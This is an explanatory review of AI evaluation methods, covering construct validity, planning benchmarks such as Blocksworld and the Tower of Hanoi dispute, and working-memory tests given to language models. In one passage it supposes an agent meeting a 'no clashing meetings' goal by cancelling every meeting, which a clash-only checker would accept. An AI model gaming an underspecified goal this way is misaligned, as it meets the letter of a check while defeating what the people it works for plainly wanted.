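The usual remedy is to give people several different tests of an ability and analyse what the scores have in common. *Developmental Changes in the Structure of Executive Function* took this approach but says that it can't eliminate the problem. AI evaluators have an advantage because they can run a model on thousands of versions of a task and remove most of the random noise. But if all the versions share an irrelevant demand, such as a difficult answer format, running more of them won't remove its effect.

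### One name for several abilities

Psychologists call it the "jingle" fallacy to assume that two tests measure the same thing because they share a name, and the "jangle" fallacy to assume that they measure different things because their names differ. Both mistakes are easy to make with AI agents. Anthropic uses "working memory" for the context window, while Burnell and colleagues use it for an ability to manipulate information. Conversely, a test of prospective memory and a test of "goal maintenance" could both be scored on the same missed reminder.

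Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for both problems. They collected the scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, and checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked the models in similar orders. They excluded benchmarks with unreliable or bunched-up scores, which left 48.

Safety benchmarks with the same label often disagreed. This doesn't prove that they were poorly constructed, because a concept like bias may have several parts. Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem: those labeled "reasoning" and "knowledge" often agreed across the two labels as closely as within each. A further analysis predicted the models' answers to individual questions, using either one ability for two benchmarks or a separate ability for each. Separate abilities for a reasoning benchmark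 and a knowledge benchmark improved the prediction by an average of only 0.011, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, the improvement was 0.062.

Sharing a test format, such as multiple choice or grading by another model, predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as testing the same concept did. If two planning benchmarks agree, an evaluator should therefore check whether they also use the same kind of grader.

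These results don't show that reasoning and knowledge are one ability in language models. A model with more training may be better at both, and Desai and colleagues say that they didn't adjust for general ability. They also left out tasks with more than one turn, so they tested no agents. (Factor analysis, which looks for the abilities behind a table of scores, can take this question further.)

Agreement with other planning benchmarks is not enough to show that a benchmark measures planning. Sühr and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary test, "IntelliBench", whose scores correlate with those of other supposed intelligence tests. If those tests really measure the computing power used in training, the correlation suggests that IntelliBench does too.

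### Mistakes in both directions

Judging a model by human standards can lead researchers to overestimate its abilities, because its training text may have included the questions or it may use a shortcut that works only on the test. These standards can also lead them to underestimate a model by penalising it for something irrelevant. The philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2024) think researchers pay far more attention to the first risk (*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*). They distinguish performance, which is how closely behaviour meets a standard on a task, from competence, which is the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. For example, a student may perform well by cheating without being competent, or be competent but perform badly because of panic.

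Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a model's failure always indicates a lack of competence. One of their examples is a 2022 study in which people did better than language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with nested clauses. In 2023, Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

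Researchers sometimes disagree about which demands of a task are irrelevant to the ability being tested. Early language models could complete patterns of letters about as well as people, but did worse with a shuffled alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell saw this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting, which those models did badly without a tool.

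A model may also fail for two reasons that have less to do with the question. It may have too little room to write out its steps, or something else in the network may interfere with a general method it has learned. Researchers found this interference in small networks trained to do modular addition, which is addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. The networks had already formed a general method, but memorised answers still spoiled their results.

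Millière and Rathkopf also warn against "mechanistic chauvinism", dismissing a model's success because its method isn't human. On their view, a model with a general but unfamiliar method of addition can add, while one that looks up memorised sums can't, because it will fail on new ones. Evaluators can apply the same standard to planning. A model that solves the Tower of Hanoi by the smallest-disc trick might do badly if the discs start scattered over the pegs, because the trick no longer guarantees the shortest solution. If the model still finds short solutions, it hardly matters whether a person would use the same method.

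The claim that a model failed because of an irrelevant demand can be tested by removing the demand, as Lampinen did, and checking whether the score rises. Without such a test, defenders of a model could excuse every failure this way.

Auxiliary factors are harder to identify in tests of working memory. Millière and Rathkopf describe a student who can't solve a maths problem mentally but succeeds with pen and paper, and they treat the missing paper as an auxiliary factor. That makes sense in a maths test, but in a working memory test it depends on whether the evaluator's definition of working memory allows writing things down.

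### Why not report only the tasks?

An evaluator who accepts these objections might give up psychological terms and report only success rates. There is a good case for this, since finding out which of two agents sends more reminders doesn't require a theory of memory. Sühr and colleagues discuss this position as an alternative view and cite Moritz Hardt's argument that benchmarks have driven progress in machine learning by ranking models on shared tasks. When researchers rebuilt two image-recognition benchmarks, the accuracy scores changed but the rankings stayed the same.

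But a success rate doesn't explain a failure, so the developer can't use it to decide what to repair or to predict how the agent will do on other delayed tasks. "The agent forgot its intention" is a testable hypothesis. If it's true, the agent should do better with less demanding work in the meantime, or with a conspicuous cue on Thursday. If the agent never understood that it had to send a reminder, neither change should help much.

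Psychology also offers controls that an evaluator working only from a list of tasks might not think of, such as the demanding second activity in tests of prospective memory and the irrelevant material in Baddeley and Hitch's experiments. An evaluator can use these controls without assuming that the agent works like a person.

Millière and Rathkopf recommend using human abilities as a "search template" for investigating models, not as a requirement that models have to meet. They expect researchers to revise the categories as they learn how models work, and perhaps to end up with quite different ones. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, adds that people will interpret a word like "reasoning" as they would for a person, so researchers should start from the human meaning. But if a test turns out not to match that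 meaning, a familiar name will mislead more people than an unfamiliar one.

Sühr and colleagues also want to keep using constructs, and they want researchers to develop ones that distinguish between AI models in meaningful ways. They note that experimenters can alter a model's training data or context much more freely than they can alter a person's. The two sides disagree mainly about where to start and when to apply the name of a human construct to a model. Researchers can borrow the design of a control from psychology with little risk, because the control only has to separate two explanations, but they need more evidence to claim that a model has "poor working memory".

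### Three accounts of what the evidence must show

Freiesleben, a philosopher of science, compares three accounts of construct validity. To see how they differ, suppose a model solves hard logic problems but often fails to reverse a list of eight words when it must answer without writing out steps. An evaluator concludes that the model has poor working memory.

Under the causal account of validity, which Denny Borsboom and colleagues proposed in 2004, a test is valid if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the score. An evaluator who uses a reversal task to measure a model's working memory would have to show that the model has a mechanism that stores and manipulates items, and that the condition of this mechanism affects the score. Evidence could come from damaging part of the network and finding that the model gets worse at reversal and other memory tasks but keeps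 its vocabulary.

Freiesleben thinks the causal definition demands too much. Researchers have mostly found mechanisms inside models for narrow things, such as facts about Paris or adding numbers. Sühr and colleagues adopt the definition and are more hopeful, because researchers can intervene directly on a model. But they also use human working memory as an example of how long such work takes. Psychologists began to distinguish it from short-term memory in 1974 and were still gathering evidence for the distinction decades later.

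**The argument-based account**, which Freiesleben calls inferential, comes from Samuel Messick and Michael Kane. It concerns whether the evidence justifies a particular interpretation or use of a score. An evaluator who wants to keep the model away from jobs with many instructions needs evidence that its failures extend to other lists and to instructions in real work. The argument for restricting the model could fail even if the score is accurate, because a harness with a notes file might make the weakness irrelevant.

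This account suits a company deciding where to use an agent, but Freiesleben objects that it offers little help in saying what working memory is. An evaluator could justify that decision without finding out whether the model had trouble storing the words, reversing them or following the instruction.

**The network account.** Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a "nomological network", a web of lawful relations to other constructs and to things researchers can observe. In this account, working memory is whatever has the right relations to such things as reversing lists and reasoning. The evaluator's claim then implies that the model should do badly on other working-memory tasks, and probably have some trouble with reasoning too.

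Freiesleben prefers the network account because it gives constructs a definite meaning without requiring them to exist as parts of a model. He suggests that researchers start with a network (he uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human abilities) and design a benchmark for each narrow task. They would then check that the scores correlate only where the network predicts, and resolve any conflicts. In his example, reasoning should correlate with working memory but not with emotional intelligence.

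The model in the example creates such a conflict, since it reasons well but fails at reversal. Either the test is bad, or working memory has a different place in models than in people. Freiesleben says researchers should usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature. He accepts that the human network may also need revision.

If models really do combine strong reasoning with weak working memory, his preference for blaming the benchmark could hide this by leading researchers to rewrite their tests until the two correlate. The network's laws also describe patterns across many test-takers, so a single unusual model can't refute them. Calling a model's working memory "poor" requires a comparison with other models, with people or with the demands of a job.

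The accounts can be combined, and Freiesleben cites proposals to do so. In the reversal example, an evaluator could sensibly start by using the network to choose further tests, and then experiment on the likely cause. The evaluator could vary the number of words, or ask the model to repeat them without reversing them. If the model can repeat twenty words but not reverse five, "poor working memory" is too vague, because the problem is in manipulating the words. This is modest causal evidence, and it doesn't require finding a memory store inside the model.

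### How benchmark designers handle validity

Designers of AI benchmarks often leave these questions open. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) began with 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, dated 2018 to 2024. Keyword searches reduced these to 2,189, the language model GPT-4o mini narrowed them to 522, and human reviewers kept 445.

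Twenty-nine experts coded how each paper defined what it measured, chose its tasks, scored the answers and justified its claims. Two reviewers independently coded a random 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, that equals agreement on about 76% of papers, so small differences between the percentages below don't mean much.

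| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they measured | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with another benchmark of something similar | 35.2% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) were of concepts with contested meanings, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The review excludes company benchmarks not published at these conferences, and its coverage ends before most current tests of long-running agents appeared, so practice may have changed since.

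Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark designers should define what they want to measure, exclude unrelated demands, choose representative tasks, and explain the limits of any data they reuse. They should also check whether models have already seen the questions, use statistics to compare models, analyse the errors, and justify the claim that the benchmark measures what its name suggests.

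Several of these arguments would change how an evaluator builds a planning benchmark. If answers must follow a strict format, the evaluator should test separately whether the model can produce that format. If planning has parts, such as finding a valid sequence of actions and revising it after a setback, each part should have its own score. The evaluator should also check whether poor planning caused the failures. If most failed runs contain a sound plan and a wrongly formatted answer, the benchmark needs to be fixed before anyone uses it to claim that a model can't plan.

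## Planning tests scored by a program

If an evaluator writes down the rules of a task exactly, a program can check a plan by carrying it out one action at a time. Researchers in automated planning, a branch of AI older than language models, have long compared their software this way, and they now give language models the same kinds of problems. The check doesn't depend on a person's or another model's judgment of the plan. But the evaluator still decides which problems to set, what form the answer must take and what ends a run, and these decisions can change a score a lot.

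### Executable plans and valid plans

Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, use the standard definition from classical planning. A planning task has five parts:

Π = ⟨S, A, γ, s₀, G⟩

- S is the set of states, meaning all the situations that could arise.
- A is the set of actions.
- γ is the transition function. γ(s, a) is the state that results from taking action a in state s. It has no value if a's preconditions don't hold in s, and the action is then not applicable.
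- s₀ is the start state.
- G is the set of goal states.

A plan is a list of actions. It is *executable* if every action can be applied in the state that the earlier actions produce. It is *valid* if it is executable and ends in a goal state. A task is solvable if it has at least one valid plan.

Blocksworld, the most common test problem, has a robot arm that moves blocks around on a table.

| Action | Precondition | Result |
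|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is on the table with nothing on it, and the arm is empty | The arm holds X |
| Put down X | The arm holds X | X is on the table |
| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y with nothing on X, and the arm is empty | The arm holds X, and Y is clear |
| Stack X on Y | The arm holds X, and Y has nothing on it | X is on Y, and the arm is empty |

Suppose there are three blocks. C sits on A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. Since C belongs at the bottom of the tower, a natural plan is to build upwards from it:

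1. Pick up B. This is applicable, because B is clear and the arm is empty.
2. Stack B on C. This is applicable too, because nothing is on C.
3. Pick up A. This fails, because C is still on top of A.
4. Stack A on B.

The plan uses the right blocks in a sensible order, but it isn't executable. A valid plan needs six actions: unstack C from A, put C down, and then the four actions above. A plan can also be executable without being valid. If the arm unstacks C, puts it on the table, picks up A, and stacks it on B, all four actions are legal, but B is not on C, and the arm would have to take A off B before moving B onto C.

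It's easy to leave a step out of a plan. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) illustrates Blocksworld with three blocks on a table and gives "stack a on b" as a complete solution. The checker would reject this plan under the rules above, because the arm has to pick up block a before stacking it.

Researchers usually write such rules in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), for which a standard checking program, VAL, already exists.

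### From five blocks to hundreds

Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues built the best-known planning test for language models, *PlanBench* (2022). Its main set has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, and none needs more than 16 actions. Early results were poor. GPT-3 and InstructGPT solved no five-block problems in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023).

PlanBench also has versions that replace the words for actions and facts with unrelated ones. The problem stays the same, so a program that searches through the states is unaffected, but a model that relies on familiar phrases about blocks should do worse. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of the renamed ones, and 37.3% when the new names were random. Earlier models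 solved at most a few percent of the renamed problems.

Five-block problems are no longer much of a test. The strongest recent results come from *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, a 2026 revision of a study by Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025). They generated 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, and some plans in the set have more than 1,000 actions. The models had no tools. VAL checked that their plans were valid, but the plans did not have to be the shortest possible. For comparison, the researchers ran three classical planners on the same problems. These programs search systematically for a plan using the formal rules. Two had won tracks of the 2023 competition, and each of the three had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem.

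| Solver | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (classical planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The general claim that language models can't produce valid plans for formally stated problems is therefore out of date. GPT-5 found a valid plan with 1,729 steps in a domain about operating a lift.

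The lead over classical planners is less secure. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems in Spanner, where DecStar solved 38, but only 16 in Rovers, where LAMA solved 34. Corrêa and colleagues note that the models do especially well where a plan repeats the same pattern of actions. Running all three classical planners and keeping any valid plan would have solved at least 253 problems, more than any model did. This would also take little compute, because the planners typically finish within seconds on one processor core, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory to run. Corrêa and colleagues say that classical planners still have a decisive advantage at finding the shortest plan.

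### What renaming shows

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems when random strings replaced all the names, while DeepSeek-R1 solved 64 fewer. Recognising the old problems under their new names doesn't seem to explain why Gemini's score held up. Corrêa and colleagues read its written reasoning and found that it regularly identified four of the domains from their structure, including Blocksworld and the box-pushing game Sokoban, but never identified the other four. Its net loss was seven problems in each group.

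Debnath and colleagues gradually renamed the facts in Blocksworld, and a language model's rate of valid plans fell from 67.5% with none renamed to 40.0% with all renamed. The model never declined to answer, but it wrote more malformed actions and more actions whose preconditions didn't hold. The shortest plan was the same throughout, so the extra failures can't come from harder planning problems.

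If planning means reasoning about any set of stated rules, a model that needs familiar words is worse at planning than its ordinary score suggests. But an office agent will always work with words like "meeting" and "room", so a test that penalises it for confusion over random strings may measure an ability it doesn't need. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues took the second view. They gave objects random names so that models couldn't just recall published plans, but kept the names of actions meaningful. Reporting scores for both familiar and random wording shows how much a model depends on the wording.

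### Writing a whole plan and acting step by step

All the tests so far ask for a complete plan, but an agent acts step by step. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested both formats in October 2026. They wrote 50 tasks in five domains, with eight solvable and two unsolvable tasks in each. Blocksworld, Gripper (a robot carrying balls between rooms) and Logistics (moving packages by truck and plane) are old domains. The two new ones involve assigning internet traffic to servers and placing hospital patients in beds. The shortest plans for the solvable tasks range from 2 to 63 actions.

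The models received only a description in ordinary English, not the PDDL rules that VAL used to check every action. GPT-5 wrote the descriptions from those rules, and the researchers checked them by hand.

The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. When writing whole plans, each model worked under six prompting methods. These ranged from simply asking for a plan to "Tree of Thoughts", which has the model extend and score several partial plans. When acting, each model worked in three agent designs:

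- ReAct has the model write a reasoning step and then make one tool call at a time.
- Reflexion adds notes on lessons from badly formed calls.
- Critic has a second copy of the model review each proposed action.

With one run per task, this came to 1,200 attempts at whole plans and 600 acting runs, or 1,800 episodes in all.

| Model | Whole plan, simple request | Whole plan, best method | Acting, best design |
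|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 77.5% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0% | 65.0% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.5% | 27.5% | 7.5% |

These are percentages of the 40 solvable tasks. The best result, about 78%, came from GPT-4o when it wrote out its reasoning before the plan. With so few tasks, the uncertainty is large. The 95% interval is 65% to 90% for that result and 25% to 55% for GPT-4o's 40%.

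Most failures, like the one in the three-block example, involved an action whose preconditions didn't hold. This fault appeared in 89% of the whole plans that failed and ended 84% of the failed acting runs. Acting agents could ask for the current state at any point, and their instructions advised doing so when unsure, but they checked it before only 7.3% of their actions. In 58% of the runs with at least one action, the agent never checked.

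The more elaborate methods helped little. Tree of Thoughts used about 22 times as many tokens as a simple request and lowered the success rate for three of the four models. Reflexion and Critic never beat ReAct. The critic hardly reduced illegal actions, perhaps because it received only the same history as the agent and couldn't query the state. It also caused more runs to reach their call limit, since every rejected proposal used up a call.

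None of the differences between prompting methods was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For whole plans, a difference had to be at least 25 percentage points to be significant, so some smaller gains, such as GPT-4o's 20 points from writing out its reasoning, may still be real. The choice of model mattered more than the prompting method, with average success at writing whole plans ranging from 17% to 61% across models and from 28% to 48% across methods.

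### Why acting need not be harder

One might expect acting to be harder because the agent has to use tools and could run out of calls. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that, in their test, an agent can always do at least as well as a planner that writes its whole plan in advance. The proof describes how to turn any such planner into an agent:

1. The agent makes four calls that change nothing. They return the task overview, the objects, the rules for each action and the current state, which together contain everything in the planner's description.
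2. The agent runs the planner on this information, without touching the environment.
3. If the planner produces a plan, the agent carries it out in order and then declares that it has finished. If the planner declares the task unsolvable, so does the agent.

The environment starts in the same state and follows the same rules as the checker, so a plan that passes the check also works when the agent carries it out, unless the agent exceeds its call budget. A plan with n actions needs n + 5 calls: four to read the task, n to act and one to finish. For solvable tasks, the budget is three times the length of the shortest plan or 20 calls, whichever is larger. The six-action Blocksworld plan would need 11 calls and have a budget of 20. Every successful whole plan in the study would have fitted within its budget.

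The environment therefore did not make GPT-4o's fall from 77.5% to 40% unavoidable. The cause must be how the agent design presents the task to the model, what the agent chooses to check, or when it commits to an action. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suspect overconfidence, because the agents commit to single actions before they have a complete plan and rarely check their beliefs about the state.

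The proof shows only that a better agent could exist, so it doesn't establish that explanation. The agent in the proof writes a complete plan before its first action, which none of the three designs required the model to do. The obvious next experiment is to test a design with that requirement. If it scored about 78%, the gap would come from acting too early. If it still scored about 40%, the models would have some other difficulty, perhaps in following their own plan through a long exchange of tool calls.

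### How far the October result reaches

These models are old for a study published in late 2026. The GPT-4o versions date from mid-2024, and GPT-4o-mini and Flash-Lite are their families' cheaper models. The researchers left out models trained to reason at length because the prompting methods were designed for models without that training. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved far larger problems in tests by Corrêa and colleagues, and they might do much better here. But Corrêa and colleagues had no acting condition and reported no unsolvable tasks, so their results don't show whether these models would.

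Scores also depend on how a test treats illegal actions. In the October study, an acting agent fails immediately if it tries an action whose preconditions don't hold. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose this rule because such an action could be unsafe in a real system, such as putting an infectious patient in the wrong ward. But many real tools just reject the action and return an error. A calendar agent that tries to book an occupied room, for example, can then choose another. The researchers acknowledge that merely reporting illegal actions would favour the acting agents. The 40% success rate therefore counts only runs without a single illegal action, and the same agents might succeed much more often if they could recover. The researchers recommend putting a checker between agent and environment to block illegal actions, but whether the agents would then recover is still unknown.

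The tasks are also easier than office work in one respect, because nothing is hidden or random and no other person changes anything.

### Recognising that a goal can't be reached

A valid plan proves that a task is solvable. Proving that a task is unsolvable requires ruling out every possible plan. For small problems, a program can do this by exploring all the states reachable from the start. Sometimes a short argument is enough. For example, no arrangement of blocks can have A on B, B on C and C on A.

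Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues made their ten unsolvable tasks by slightly altering solvable ones. They asked for a circular tower, removed the only truck from the destination city, or cut a server's capacity below the demand it had to handle. The instructions explained how to answer that a task was unsolvable, but the models did so in only 32 of 360 episodes (8.9%). Even this rate may overstate their ability, because 13 of the 22 correct answers from whole-plan attempts were for a single task, in which neither of the robot's grippers could ever pick up a ball.

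An agent that called every task impossible would get full marks on these ten unsolvable tasks, so an evaluator also has to count false alarms, where an agent calls a solvable task impossible. This happened only once in 1,440 episodes on solvable tasks. The models' problem was more that they rarely called any task impossible than that they couldn't tell the two kinds apart. When acting agents missed that a task was unsolvable, about nine in ten runs ended in an illegal action.

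Training a model to reason doesn't automatically teach it to recognise unsolvable problems. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues cite *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), in which o1-preview recognised 27% of unsolvable Blocksworld problems, although it solved nearly all the ordinary ones. A high score on solvable tasks is poor evidence that an agent will notice an impossible request, so evaluators need to test this separately. Newer models may have improved.

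### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published a planning test that included impossible problems, and the programs that scored it counted every attempt at them as a failure. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gave reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, four puzzles that could be made steadily larger, one of which was the Tower of Hanoi. The models had to list every move, and a program accepted any legal solution, even if it wasn't the shortest.

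On every puzzle, the models' accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. In the Tower of Hanoi this began at seven or eight discs, which need 127 and 255 moves. Around that point the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution algorithm made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities for planning.

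Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the test. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents share a boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but the test included such cases.

Lawsen also argued that long answers ran into output limits. At about ten tokens per move, 12 discs need roughly 41,000 tokens and 13 need 82,000, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 could write at most 64,000. In one replication, a model wrote that it was stopping to avoid making the answer too long. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves, several models did very well with 15 discs, though he ran too few trials for a firm result. He acknowledged that most models failed before nine discs, well within their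 limits, and thought they were choosing to stop early.

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple replied with a revised version that dropped river-crossing problems with six or more pairs and Hanoi problems with more than 12 discs, but kept their conclusion. They pointed out that models already failed river crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings. In Hanoi with eight discs, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255. This is good evidence against Lawsen's explanation, because shortening an answer leaves out later moves but doesn't explain an illegal move near the start.

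They also rejected programs as answers, because standard solutions to these puzzles are probably in the training data. Lawsen's program test has this weakness, since writing the Hanoi program is a textbook exercise and a model can pass by remembering it. The move list has a different problem, since a model that knows the method can still fail by losing track of the discs. An evaluator can't tell from either format whether a model can *find* a solution.

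### Later reruns

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested whether output length caused the failures by letting Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Tower of Hanoi in stages. Each prompt gave the current position and asked for only the next few moves. The model still struggled with about eight discs or more. Two copies taking turns did worse, often moving discs back and forth legally without reaching the goal. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) found a similar limit, roughly seven to eight discs, for Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1 when they had to write the whole list of moves at once.

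Results on river crossing changed a lot once Dellibarda Varela and colleagues removed the impossible cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved a problem with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four people, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three. The larger problem can be solved with a simple routine in which one pair stays in the boat and takes the other pairs across one at a time. This needs 197 crossings but almost no looking ahead. With a boat for three people, far fewer sequences work, and the solver has to find one of them.

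The number of moves is therefore a poor guide to how much planning a puzzle requires. Debnath and colleagues nevertheless define difficulty as the length of the shortest plan. They find that an old formula from automated planning, which assumes that actions never undo anything, accurately ranks problems by this length without solving them (a mean correlation of 0.93). This ranking wouldn't identify the hard river crossings, though. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also warn that long Gripper plans repeat a simple pattern, while short Blocksworld plans can involve goals that interfere with each other.

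Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, examined why supplying the algorithm doesn't help. They told Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 exactly how to choose each move in a ten-disc puzzle, and asked for only the first part of the solution. They also shuffled the disc labels so that a memorised list would be useless. Accuracy still fell as they asked for more moves, following a curve they had derived by assuming that small errors accumulate inside the model. They conclude that the failures don't show a collapse of reasoning.

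A good fit doesn't prove that this is the mechanism, since other processes could produce a similar curve. But Raju and Netrapalli and the Apple researchers agree on the main observation that these models couldn't reliably carry out a long procedure even when the prompt gave it to them. If planning means working out the sequence of actions, the models had no planning left to do. Their failure is better described as one of execution or state tracking.

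Newer models fail at different points. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on nine puzzles at increasing levels of difficulty. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded at the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi. GPT-5 Pro failed at that level but did best on a logic puzzle and a checker-jumping puzzle. If the puzzles measured a single planning ability, the models should have ranked more consistently across them. The evidence is weak because the results are only a pass or a failure at each level. The scoring also shares part of the problem with Apple's test, since "collapse" includes answers that the program couldn't read or that hit a length limit.

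Critics of Apple's study were right that some of the river crossing puzzles were impossible and that a failed move list doesn't show an inability to plan. They were probably wrong that output limits explained the Hanoi failures at around eight discs.

### What a valid plan leaves open

A plan that passes the program's check reaches the stated goal under the stated rules, no matter who or what wrote it. Few other tests of agents give such a clear result. But people rarely state their goals and rules completely.

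The manager in the earlier example asked an agent to rearrange the calendar so that nobody had two meetings at once. An agent could do that by cancelling every meeting. A program that checks only for clashes would accept this plan, because nobody wrote down that the meetings still have to happen. A formal test can't show whether an agent would notice the missing condition or ask about it, because the evaluator has to specify the whole goal before the program can score anything.

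Agents also have to discover rules. The October 2026 tasks describe every action's requirements and effects, but an office agent may not learn that a room needs approval until it gets an error message, or that Friday afternoons are off limits until a colleague gets angry. An agent that plans perfectly from a full list of rules could still be bad at discovering them.

The check also doesn't show how the agent arrived at its plan. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often solved Blocksworld problems by putting all the blocks on the table and then building the required towers from scratch. This always works but can be wasteful. If the only change needed in a tower of ten is to move the top block to the table, two actions are enough, while this routine takes 34, and a checker that accepts any valid plan gives both the same mark.

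Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues partly address this by also scoring efficiency, which they define as the length of the shortest plan divided by the length of the agent's plan. The routine would score 2/34, or about 0.06. On their much smaller problems, 83% of the successful plans were as short as possible, so those models were not just following a wasteful routine. They may still have followed an efficient one, like the smallest-disc trick in the Tower of Hanoi, and evidence from inside the model might show whether they did.

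## Human working-memory tests given to language models

The models in the Tower of Hanoi tests made illegal moves even when the prompt told them how to choose each move, perhaps because they lost track of the discs. Psychologists have tests of how well people keep track of information, and since 2023 researchers have given several of them to language models. The results look contradictory. GPT-3.5 seemed to have about the same limit as a person on one test, while later models repeated 50 digits almost perfectly on another. Part of the explanation is that a model can reread the test items in its context window, while a person has to remember them.

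### How n-back and span tests work

In an n-back test, a person sees letters one at a time and says whether each is the same as the one n places earlier. In a 2-back test with the letters K, T, K, R, T, R, the third letter matches the first and the sixth matches the fourth. The person has to keep the last two letters in mind and drop the older one whenever a new letter appears.

Span tests measure how long a list someone can recall. In a digit span test, the person hears digits such as 5, 2, 8 and repeats them in the same order (forward span) or in reverse (backward span). Typical adults manage about seven digits forward and five backward.

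Complex span tests add a second task between the items. In operation span, the person might judge whether (5 × 2) + 1 = 8 is correct, see the digit 3, judge another equation, see the digit 5, and then recall 3 and 5. Reading span works the same way, but the person judges whether sentences make sense and remembers words.

### Did GPT-3.5 have a human-like limit?

Gong, Wan and Wang (2023), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, gave n-back tests to GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model then behind ChatGPT. For 1-back, 2-back and 3-back, they used 50 sequences of 24 letters each, with eight matches per sequence. They scored the answers with d′ ("d-prime"), which measures how well someone tells matches from non-matches:

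d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of matches that the model reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-matches that it reports as matches. The function z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A hit rate of 69% and a false-alarm rate of 31% give a d′ of about 1. Accuracy would be misleading here, because a model that always answered "no match" would be right 67% of the time but have a d′ of zero.

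Gong and colleagues defined a model's capacity as the n at which its d′ falls to about 1. GPT-3.5 reached that point at 3-back, where people's performance also typically drops sharply. They concluded that the model had a capacity limit "strikingly similar to that of humans" and suggested that the underlying mechanisms might be alike in some respects.

The researchers chose the threshold of 1 themselves, and the limit it gave varied a lot between versions of the test. When they told the model after each letter whether its previous answer was right, which usually helps people, GPT-3.5's d′ was no longer significantly above 1 even at 2-back. When they surrounded the letters with random symbols, it wasn't significantly above 1 even at 1-back. GPT-4 stayed above 1 at all three levels, and they didn't find its limit because harder tests would have cost too much.

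Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, suspected that GPT-3.5 had misunderstood the task. They used the same letter sequences but asked each model to name the earlier letter it was comparing with the current one, so a wrong answer showed which letter the model was using. They also showed each model a complete worked example before every test. The table gives the share of answers that named the correct earlier letter.

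| Model | 1-back | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 100% | 9% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 51% | 43% |
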